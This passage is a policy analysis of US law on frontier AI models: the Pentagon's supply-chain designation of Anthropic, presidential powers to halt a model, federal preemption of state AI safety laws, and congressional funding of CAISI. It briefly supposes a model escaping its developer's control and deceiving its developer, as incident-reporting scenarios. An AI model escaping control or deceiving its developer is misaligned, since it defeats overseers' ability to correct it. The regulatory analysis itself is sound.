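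The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

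Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met that law's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Congress had tried to limit this power by requiring agencies to consider less intrusive measures first. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from the company. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A limit like this gives a company a legal argument, but judges often accept the government's account of an emergency. The D.C. Circuit stressed that the country was in an active military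 conflict when it refused to suspend the designation in April.

*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry trade group CCIA, criticizes the September decision for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk. The concern is reasonable, because many suppliers limit how customers may use their products. If insisting on such a limit is evidence that a supplier might sabotage its product, the Pentagon can use a law aimed at spies to win a dispute over contract terms.

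### Other powers the president could use

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind Biden's reporting rule. It lets the president make companies fill defense orders before other orders. Hegseth suggested it could make Anthropic supply Claude without the two restrictions. He never tried, so no court has decided whether the act can force a company to sell a product on terms it has rejected. The threat later hurt the government in Lin's court, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security only days before Hegseth called the company a danger.

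Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used the act to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia, so it may cover remote use of a model more easily than export law does. But the act exempts "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the act is an even weaker basis for the June order.

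The Federal Trade Commission can investigate AI companies under its ordinary consumer protection powers. It began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and later confirmed that it had subpoenaed both. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that in late October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

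The commission can act against deception, and also against practices that substantially harm consumers, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits don't outweigh it. This second power is a poor basis for requiring safety tests before anyone has been hurt. But the commission often settles cases with orders that last 20 years and require outside audits, so it could impose binding safety duties on one company at a time without Congress. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models.

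### What a statute changes in court

In the 1952 steel case, Justice Robert Jackson agreed that Truman could not seize the mills, but later courts have relied more on his separate opinion than on the majority's. In it, he judged a president's power by what Congress had done on the same subject.

| What Congress has done | How strong the president's position is |
|---|---|
| Authorized the action, directly or by implication | Strongest: he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate |
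| Neither authorized nor prohibited it | Uncertain: he has only his own powers, in an area where Congress may share authority |
| Prohibited it, directly or by implication | Weakest: he has only the powers that Congress cannot take away |

Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had written other procedures for dealing with strikes and, in 1947, had rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants.

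Commerce would say that Congress authorized the June order in the Export Control Reform Act. If a court found that using a model is not an export, the government would need another source of power. It could point out that Congress had never prohibited the president from blocking a model, and claim that his constitutional powers over defense and foreign affairs were enough.

A statute that set out when and how officials may stop a model would greatly weaken that claim. A president who ignored it would have to show that the Constitution gave him a power Congress could not limit. The Supreme Court accepted such an argument in 2015 about the power to recognize foreign governments. The argument would be much harder to make about exports, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

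Anthropic's victory in California also shows the value of specific limits. The company won its claims based on the procurement statute, free speech and due process, but lost its broader claim that officials had violated the separation of powers.

### Clauses that would constrain another June letter

Most of the protections missing in June are in the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure. The table compares the two.

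| Protection | The June letter | The FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Required finding | Lutnick cited legal provisions but gave no factual basis | The secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Notice | The order applied at once | The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time |
| Time limit | Until further notice | 45 days at first, then renewable 90-day orders |
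| Appeal | The company could apply for a license, but had little chance in court | The company gets a hearing, and can go to court after a final order |
| Report to Congress | Lutnick had no duty to report this particular order | The secretary must report within three days |

Anthropic's draft would require a judge to agree before the government blocked a model, which makes it stricter on this point. Under the SAFE draft, the MONITOR Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could at least invoke the Administrative Procedure Act, which was unavailable for the June letter.

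If the FRONTIER Act had been law in June, its most important effect would have been to require Lutnick to find that a jailbreak of Fable 5 threatened mass harm. He would also have had to defend that finding at a hearing if the company demanded one. That would have been difficult if much weaker models could do the same things as the jailbroken model. Congress would also have known about the order and the reasons for it by 15 June.

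The right to go to court would have helped less, because the controls lasted 18 days and the FRONTIER Act keeps most challenges out of court during the first 45 days. A company that loses its main product for a few weeks will usually settle with the government before a judge can hear the case. Congress could shorten the 45-day period, or let a judge quickly check whether the secretary had any evidence.

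The FRONTIER Act's procedure might not apply to another letter like the one in June, because Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence rather than a catastrophic risk. To close that gap, Congress would need to change the export law. It could decide whether remote use of a model is an export. It could also make any "is informed" letter about a model expire after a few weeks unless Commerce replaced it with a published rule. Officials could still act overnight if they learned that a foreign spy service was using a model.

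### Why one chamber can't cancel an order

The Supreme Court has ruled out a simpler check that members who distrust the administration might prefer, in which the commerce secretary could stop a model but either the House or the Senate could cancel the order by majority vote. Congress put clauses like this, called legislative vetoes, into nearly 200 laws, but the Court struck them down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

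Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, stayed in the United States after his visa expired. Immigration officials let him remain, using a power Congress had given the attorney general. The same law let either chamber overrule such decisions, and the House voted to do so. The Court held that this vote was legislation because it changed the rights of someone outside Congress. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass legislation and present it to the president. A clause that let both chambers cancel an order without giving the president a chance to veto would fail for the same reason.

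Congress can still write a clause that lets it cancel an order by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. Congress amended the law on national emergencies this way in 1985. When it voted in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

An expiry date is more useful, because the president then needs Congress to act. The law could end every halting order after 90 days unless both chambers passed an extension, which the president would presumably sign. A filibuster could block the extension and allow an unsafe model back into use, but Congress could prevent that by guaranteeing every extension a quick vote that requires only a simple majority in the Senate.

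## Should a federal law override state AI laws?

Most of the bills that would limit the president's power to halt an AI model also specify what states may require of its developer. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has divided Congress more than any other question about AI. It also divides each party. Some Republicans who want few rules dislike having the federal government overrule the states, and some Democrats who want strict rules would accept a single federal standard.

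Members of Congress can compromise more easily on how often auditors should visit a company than on who makes the rules. The dispute also involves people who have no interest in frontier models. States have passed AI laws on children's chatbots, sexual deepfakes, hiring software and imitations of singers' voices, and a loosely worded federal law could preempt many of them at once. Preemption is probably what AI companies most want from Congress, so it is the main concession that supporters of safety rules can offer.

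### What the three state laws require

The Future of Privacy Forum compared the federal June draft with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which share a design. All three state measures cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework. All covered developers, including smaller ones, must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

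| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Filings on who owns the company | None | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
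| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |

The start dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which calls the Illinois audits the first of their kind in any state.

The state laws have a gap that the federal bills would partly fill. Companies must report most kinds of incident only if the model has caused actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a loss of property. A company might therefore have no duty to tell California that it had lost control of a model if no harm resulted, unless the model had deceived its developer.

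### The case for one national rule

Developers offer the same frontier model in every state because training a separate version for each would be expensive, so they will usually follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. Supporters of preemption object to the cost of complying. They also object that Texans can't vote out the California legislators whose rules end up applying to the models Texans use.

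State laws on frontier safety do not yet create much of a patchwork. The three laws have similar wording, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires a yearly auditor already meets the strictest version of those two duties. The complaint about a patchwork is more convincing for other AI laws. California's AB 2013 makes developers post summaries of their training data. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it has no size threshold, so it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest laboratories. Small companies also have less money for lawyers to compare their duties in a dozen states.

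Supporters also argue that state rules hold American developers back while Chinese competitors don't have to follow them. The harm would come mostly from delay, and the three frontier laws cause little delay. They require documents, reports and, in Illinois, an audit, but none makes a company wait for state approval before releasing a model. The argument would be much stronger against a state licensing law, and nothing in federal law now clearly stops a state from passing one.

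Bullock opposes broad preemption but thinks the serious work of regulating AI will have to be federal. He doubts that states could run complicated national security programs, and he wants Congress to start building federal expertise now because doing so will take more than a few months. These are reasons to pass a federal law, but Congress could pass one without overriding state laws.

### The case for keeping state laws

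While Congress does not act, states are the only source of binding rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and three enacted such laws in less than a year. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group ARI, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". He said the June draft would turn the minimum protections in state laws into a federal maximum. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

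State laws also limit what a president can undo. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement on his first day in office, but he can't revoke SB 53, and he doesn't choose the officials who enforce it. If Congress replaced SB 53 with the same duties in federal law and the commerce secretary neglected them, companies could escape both the state and federal rules. The June draft would reduce this danger by giving state attorneys general a role in enforcement. However, they could enforce only the federal rules, which depend partly on standards and auditor licenses from the Commerce Department.

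Bullock worries most that a federal override would block laws that states have not yet written. He thinks the three existing state laws were always meant as a foundation. As models become more capable and their risks harder to deny, he expects states to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Even a temporary ban on state AI laws could block these. Because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, he fears that a weak federal framework from 2026 could stay in place indefinitely.

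Opponents of preemption must still concede that the state laws are modest. A company can satisfy SB 53 with a vague framework, and no state has anything like the federal government's classified tests. Keeping the laws preserves a minimum of disclosure and the option of doing more later.

### The moratorium and the defense bill

House Republicans made the first serious attempt at preemption in the spring of 2025, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban exempted laws that made AI easier to use, and the bill set no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The House passed it on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

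Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one without 60 votes. The limits on such bills forced Cruz to rewrite the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. Tennessee has a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she soon abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike it, with only Tillis opposed.

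Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium after the compromise collapsed. The vote shows that hardly any senators would defend a ban on state laws that offered nothing in return, but it is weaker evidence of how they would view a trade like the one in the June draft.

Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise hoped to add it to the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Trump supported the idea, saying the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). But the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and some Republicans also objected. House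 leaders left preemption out of the bill in early December, so neither chamber voted on it.

### What the December 2025 order can do

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order on 11 December 2025 called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome of those laws and deny some broadband money to states that had them, and told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants. He also asked his AI and science advisers to recommend a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

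The order could not override any state law by itself. The Constitution makes federal laws and treaties supreme over state law, and a president cannot make either one alone. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only by using power that Congress has given it.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the cases of José Medellín and other Mexican prisoners, because an international court had ruled that the United States violated their rights under a treaty. Texas refused, and the Court held that the memorandum did not override the state's rules on appeals because Congress had not made the international ruling binding in American courts.

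The task force therefore has to use legal arguments that would be available without the order. One is that states may not place too heavy a burden on interstate commerce, a limit that courts infer from the Constitution. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from other states. Companies may do better by arguing that a law forces them to speak in violation of the First Amendment, at least where the law requires them to state opinions and not just facts.

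States can also challenge the president's conditions on funding, because Congress decides what states must do to receive federal money. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials, since Congress had not authorized the condition. The threat of losing money can still influence a state that doesn't want to wait for a court to rule.

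#### What the order has led to

The clearest legal fight has been in Colorado, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes as the test case. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the state's law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case on the company's side. Colorado replaced the law with a less strict one, SB 189. But federal action was not the only cause, because the legislature had already delayed the original law and had been trying to rewrite it since 2025.

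The order has done little to stop frontier safety laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Six months after Trump's warning, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and from punishing developers when other people misuse their models. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and control over their own use of AI. The White House also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator and proposed no safety duties like those in the three frontier laws.

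Congress has not enacted the federal standard that the White House recommended. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) presented Obernolte and Trahan's June draft as an answer to the White House's call. The draft was a partial answer at most, because it included the override of state law that the White House wanted but would also give the Commerce Department power to write binding rules and license auditors.

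### What "specifically regulating the development" would cover

For three years, the June draft would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have enforced laws of general application and laws on what happens after deployment.

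On the narrowest reading, the clause would override only the three frontier laws and later ones like them. Bullock thinks that would be a very reasonable trade, because the federal framework would replace the duties it removed. But Trahan's own office read the clause more broadly. Its list of state laws that would be overridden also included AB 2013 and part of California's SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. The office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption.

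No existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have to work out its meaning from similar wording elsewhere. Bullock places it between two better-known phrases, "relating to" and "expressly". Some statutes cancel any state law "relating to" a subject, which can include laws only loosely connected to it. The CAN-SPAM Act, a 2003 law on commercial email, cancels state laws that "expressly" regulate such email. A judge can usually apply the "expressly" test by reading the state law, without studying its effects.

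Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. He relies partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from animals too sick or injured to walk, and argued that this ban regulated sales, not slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court disagreed because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. If the Court had accepted California's argument, a state could have imposed almost any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in any other way.

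California lost this case mainly because a federal statute expressly displaced state rules. It won its 2023 pork case, in which the industry had no such statute and had to rely on the general limit on burdening commerce. A preemption clause from Congress would therefore give the companies a much stronger case than the December order did.

The comparison is imperfect because, as Bullock acknowledges, the meat law and the other laws he uses have broader preemption wording than the June draft. A state could argue that Congress chose the word "specifically" to protect laws that affect development only indirectly. Bullock thinks this argument would save some of those laws, but not ones whose main effect is to control how developers train or test their models.

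Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act shows how hard it would be to separate regulating AI development from regulating deployment. The act applies to companies that operate chatbots and protects children who use them. If an operator can comply by filtering a chatbot's answers, the law probably concerns deployment and would survive. If an operator can comply only by retraining the model, a court could decide that Idaho is regulating development. Whether the law survives could then depend on how well filters work at the time.

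The table applies both readings and compares them with a federal floor, a national minimum that lets states go further.

| State law | Narrow reading of the June draft | Broad reading | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Fall | Fall | Survive where they are stricter |
| California's AB 2013, on training data | Survives | Falls | Survives |
| Texas's TRAIGA, which bans building AI to make child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Survives | Its rules on development fall | Survives |
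| Colorado's SB 189, on AI used in important decisions | Survives | Probably falls | Survives |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Survives | Uncertain | Survives |
| Ordinary product liability law | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Under the broad reading, Texas could still prosecute someone for making child sexual abuse material, because that is a general crime, but it could lose its separate offense of building an AI system for that purpose. Few members of Congress would want to defend that result, and it helps explain why child safety groups opposed a bill mostly about catastrophic risk.

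The FRONTIER Act comes close to the narrow reading because it overrides only duties under state law that relate to catastrophic risk. The bill expressly protects state laws on minors, the use of AI and states' own purchases, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed this version, according to Capitol Releases. Bullock, who had called the draft harmful on balance, called the new bill the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere.

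Even with narrower wording, the bill could end Illinois's yearly audits while the Commerce Department was still deciding how federal auditing should work. AVERI, the AI auditing group, wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. ARI said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill was better than the draft but still needed major work.

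### How a federal floor would work

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control on a Monday and injures someone, which counts as an incident under every law. The June draft would have given the company 15 days to report it to the Commerce Department and barred New York from enforcing its own deadline. If the same federal rule were instead a minimum that states could exceed, the company would have to tell New York by Thursday but would still have 15 days to tell Commerce.

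If the federal deadline were 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act, New York's report would arrive no sooner than the federal one. It would still give state officials their own information to act on if Commerce ignored the incident. Companies might avoid some duplicate paperwork, because SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict.

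It is not always clear which of two laws is stricter. The June draft counted some incidents that harmed nobody, while the state laws cover a kind of deception that the draft left out. Congress could avoid that comparison by leaving in force any state law that a company can obey along with the federal one. If a company could not obey both, the federal law would prevail.

### Why the late 2026 bills keep stronger state laws

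Trahan's November revision, the SAFE AI Act draft and Schiff's MONITOR Act, the three leading bills of late 2026, would all keep state laws that are stronger than the federal rule. Trahan had the clearest political reason to change her position. She needed Obernolte's support less after the November election, and accepting preemption in exchange for it had hurt her politically at home, where ARI ran advertisements against preemption.

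The SAFE draft's sponsors call their plan "a floor – not a ceiling", in the words of Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, meaning that states could set stricter rules. A floor suits the bill because if Congress canceled state laws first, companies would have few binding safety duties during the bill's 18-month delay. Maloy's support shows that a floor can also appeal to Republicans.

The Senate might still choose a ceiling, since the draft that senators were negotiating in September would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators disagreed over how far the safety rules should go, but Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the bill the most likely route to action in 2026. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the bill would at least offer federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws.

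A federal floor would not give Trump or the industry the single standard they have asked for, and could leave a company with more work than if Congress had done nothing. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the June draft's general approach but called the auditing rules "aggressive" and worried about trade secrets. Its reaction suggests that some companies would accept federal duties in return for preemption, but want lighter duties than safety advocates do.

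The White House can also threaten a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this threat to push the next Congress toward lighter rules. But Trump wants to override state AI laws, which he can't do by order, and a veto would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in force. Each new state law makes a veto worse for companies, which gives supporters of a federal floor some reason to wait.

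Building on AVERI's point about timing, Congress could compromise by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one was operating, and restoring it if Commerce stopped enforcing the federal version. Companies that wanted a single national rule would have a reason to press the administration to write the regulations and license the auditors. Advocates who expect much stronger state laws by 2029 would still object, because the compromise would eventually limit what those laws could do.

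## Can control of the testing agency and its money constrain the executive?

A federal law can replace state duties only if the Commerce Department can carry out the new ones, but its testing office, CAISI, is very small. Congress sets CAISI's budget and could write its duties into law. Both powers work best when the administration already wants the testing done, as Trump's does now. They do less to make an unwilling commerce secretary test models or act on the results.

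### How spending law steers an agency

The Antideficiency Act enforces the constitutional ban on spending without an appropriation. It forbids officials to spend more than Congress has provided or to spend money before Congress provides it. CAISI's money comes through the annual Commerce, Justice, Science bill, which funds NIST and the rest of the Commerce Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

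An appropriations bill usually gives an agency a few large sums, but Congress can direct part of a sum to a specific use. In its draft for fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) requires that "not less than" $16.4 million go to enforcing trade penalties on unfairly priced Chinese goods. If that became law, officials could not legally spend the money on anything else. The phrase "up to" is much weaker because it sets only a maximum.

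Most instructions appear in the explanatory statements that committees publish with a bill, and these statements generally do not bind an agency in court. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had closed a program for disabled children that committee reports had described for years. The Supreme Court let the closure stand because the statutes gave the agency a lump sum without mentioning the program.

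Agencies usually follow these statements anyway, because the same committees write their next budget. The committees also track whether agencies comply. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with a dollar figure in a committee report as a separate program. Agencies under that bill must submit an operating plan within 45 days of enactment and justify any request to move money between programs.

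Party control matters a lot at this stage. On 13 May 2026, Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, tried to guarantee $30 million for the Justice Department section that prosecutes corrupt officials. She lost by 25 votes to 29, according to the committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026). Democrats will probably win such committee votes from January, but the final bill will still need Trump's signature and the votes of 60 senators to end debate.

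### What CAISI has received

Congress first set aside money for CAISI in fiscal 2024, which began on 1 October 2023, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute. The fiscal 2026 statement gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

| Fiscal year | Amount for CAISI | What the figure is |
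|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Committee statement with the spending law |
| 2025 | No new figure | A full-year stopgap law continued earlier funding |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Committee statement with the spending law |
| 2027 | $11 million | NIST's estimate without an expansion |
| 2027 | $27 million | Trump's request |

Trump's request would add 34 positions. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would put $11 million of the funding increase toward rapid tests of American and foreign models, and another $5 million toward research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

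The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly by dropping projects that members of Congress had added. The administration probably values the office's work, since it wants to more than double the office's funding while cutting the agency around it. But the $5 million for "American values" shows that a president can change what an office looks for without changing any law.

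*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the House committee's bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, slightly less than Trump requested and about $118 million less than in 2026. CAISI is part of those programs, so giving it more would mean deeper cuts elsewhere in the laboratories. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that the Senate committee's bills keep most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels, which leaves more room for CAISI to grow.

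Congress already pays much more for export controls than for CAISI. The Senate bill would provide $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is about 15 times what Trump wants for CAISI, though the bureau has many other jobs. If there is another dispute like the one over Fable 5, Commerce will have many more people who can restrict a model than people who can test it.

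### Why a $100 million authorization pays for nothing

The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly seven to ten times its current funding, depending on the source. Current funding is $10 million in the spending statement and $11 million in NIST's budget, but in June 2026 the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan compared the $100 million with a "current $15M appropriation". The office also called $100 million an order of magnitude more than the current sum, which fits $10 million better.

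But CAISI could not spend any of the $100 million until Congress appropriated it. If the draft became law in March 2027, CAISI would immediately have to design a system for licensing auditors, with roughly the same budget it had before. Unless Congress passed extra money during the year, the first increase would come in the fiscal 2028 spending bill, which takes effect in October 2027 at the earliest. Appropriators would have to find that money within a fixed total that also pays for the FBI, the census and NASA.

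Congress often appropriates much less than it has authorized. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized nearly $16 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion.

An authorization can also be too low. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Obernolte to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, $7 million less than Trump had requested. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also wanted a higher figure and promised to work on it.

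Appropriators can exceed an authorized amount, but House rules let members object unless the House waives the rule, as it often does. To be sure CAISI gets $100 million, supporters need the words "not less than $100,000,000" in the text of a spending law. Even then, the president may try not to spend the money.

### What riders can do

Riders work better for stopping an activity than for starting one. Congress could use a rider to forbid Commerce to spend money enforcing another "is informed" letter about a model unless Commerce had explained the letter to the relevant committees, but that rider would not require Commerce to test the model.

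No rider appears to have blocked or forced federal policy on frontier models. The closest attempt was Cruz's failed 2025 plan to tie broadband money to state AI laws.

The best precedent is a spending rider that Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the subcommittee for the Commerce bill, added in 2011. It barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The science office took part in talks with Chinese officials anyway, and the Justice Department argued that Congress could not use a rider to control the president's diplomacy. Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) then found that the science office had violated both the rider and the Antideficiency Act. Nobody went to prison or lost a job over the violation, but Congress has kept renewing a version of the rider, which could restrict the science office's role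 in AI talks with China.

A rider on testing or export controls would raise fewer constitutional problems, because those programs depend on statutes, but getting the votes is harder. At the meeting where DeLauro lost, the House committee also rejected an amendment to bar spending on agreements to cancel offshore wind leases (Picon 2026, *House panel OKs funding bill with NOAA, science cuts*). Trump would presumably oppose a rider against his own AI policy just as strongly, so Democrats would have to be willing to hold up the whole spending bill for it.

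### Stopgap funding

Congress rarely finishes its spending bills by 1 October. It usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at about last year's rate and normally bars new projects. The current one expires on 11 December 2026. CAISI will probably have to wait for a full-year bill before it can hire most of the 34 people in Trump's request.

Republicans could pass that bill before they lose control of Congress, if enough Senate Democrats agree. If Congress instead extends the stopgap into the new year, Democrats will write the next version. They could replace CAISI's funding ceiling with a guaranteed minimum and write that minimum into the law itself. Trump would have little reason to veto a spending bill over that change, since his administration has asked for more money for CAISI.

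If the stopgap expires without a replacement, most work that does not protect life or property has to stop. CAISI might keep some staff working on an urgent threat, but routine model tests would probably halt. A shutdown is therefore an awkward threat for members who want more testing, because carrying it out would close the office they want to strengthen.

### When a president withholds the money

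Refusing to spend money that Congress has appropriated is called impoundment. Congress restricted it in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, after President Richard Nixon withheld billions of dollars from programs he disliked.

Under the act, a president who wants to cancel funding permanently must send Congress a proposal. He can hold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, and must release it if Congress does not approve the cut. A Senate majority can pass such a cut without a filibuster. Republicans used this procedure in July 2025 to cancel about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting. A president can also delay spending, for example because of a contingency, but not because he disagrees with the policy.

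The act's remedies are slow. GAO reviews withheld funds and reports to Congress. If the administration still refuses to spend the money, GAO can sue after giving Congress 25 days' notice, not counting long recesses. It sued in 1975 over housing money, and the case ended after the administration released the funds.

Other people have trouble suing over withheld money. In August 2025 Trump proposed canceling $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. GAO considers this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, illegal. Aid groups sued, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the money during the case. The Court thought the government had probably shown that the 1974 act does not allow suits like theirs. A university or safety group suing to release CAISI's money would face the same obstacle.

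A pocket rescission would be less useful against CAISI, because NIST's laboratory money normally does not expire at the end of the year. NIST carried about $81 million of it from 2025 into 2026. But the executive can easily delay spending money that does not expire. NIST reports that it received $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and committed only $38 million of it that year.

That gap does not show that anyone withheld money for political reasons, because a late budget or slow hiring could also explain it. In mid-June 2026, Gates and Szakal listed NIST's fiscal 2026 spending plan as under executive branch review, although Congress had appropriated the money in January. The Stand Up for Science Foundation describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend research money. In response, the new Senate bills would add more reporting on spending plans. Reports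 would let members notice a delay at CAISI while there was still time to bargain over it, but would not release the money.

### What codifying CAISI would change

Congress has been trying to establish the office in law since 2024. Senators Cantwell, Todd Young of Indiana, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April of that year. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and it expired when the 118th Congress ended.

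Young reintroduced it in 2026 as S. 3952. According to DLA Piper, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act incorporated its text into their June draft. The draft also covered the 2024 bill's other subjects, such as shared facilities for testing AI and coalitions with allied countries on standards. Lawmakers have therefore kept proposing to codify the office through changes of president, party control and the office's name, but the proposal has never been a high enough priority to get its own floor vote.

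Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is the clearest example of a modest version. It would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. The commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish it and three months to appoint a director. The director would have to evaluate American and foreign frontier models and create a process for voluntary testing agreements, including classified tests for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear threats.

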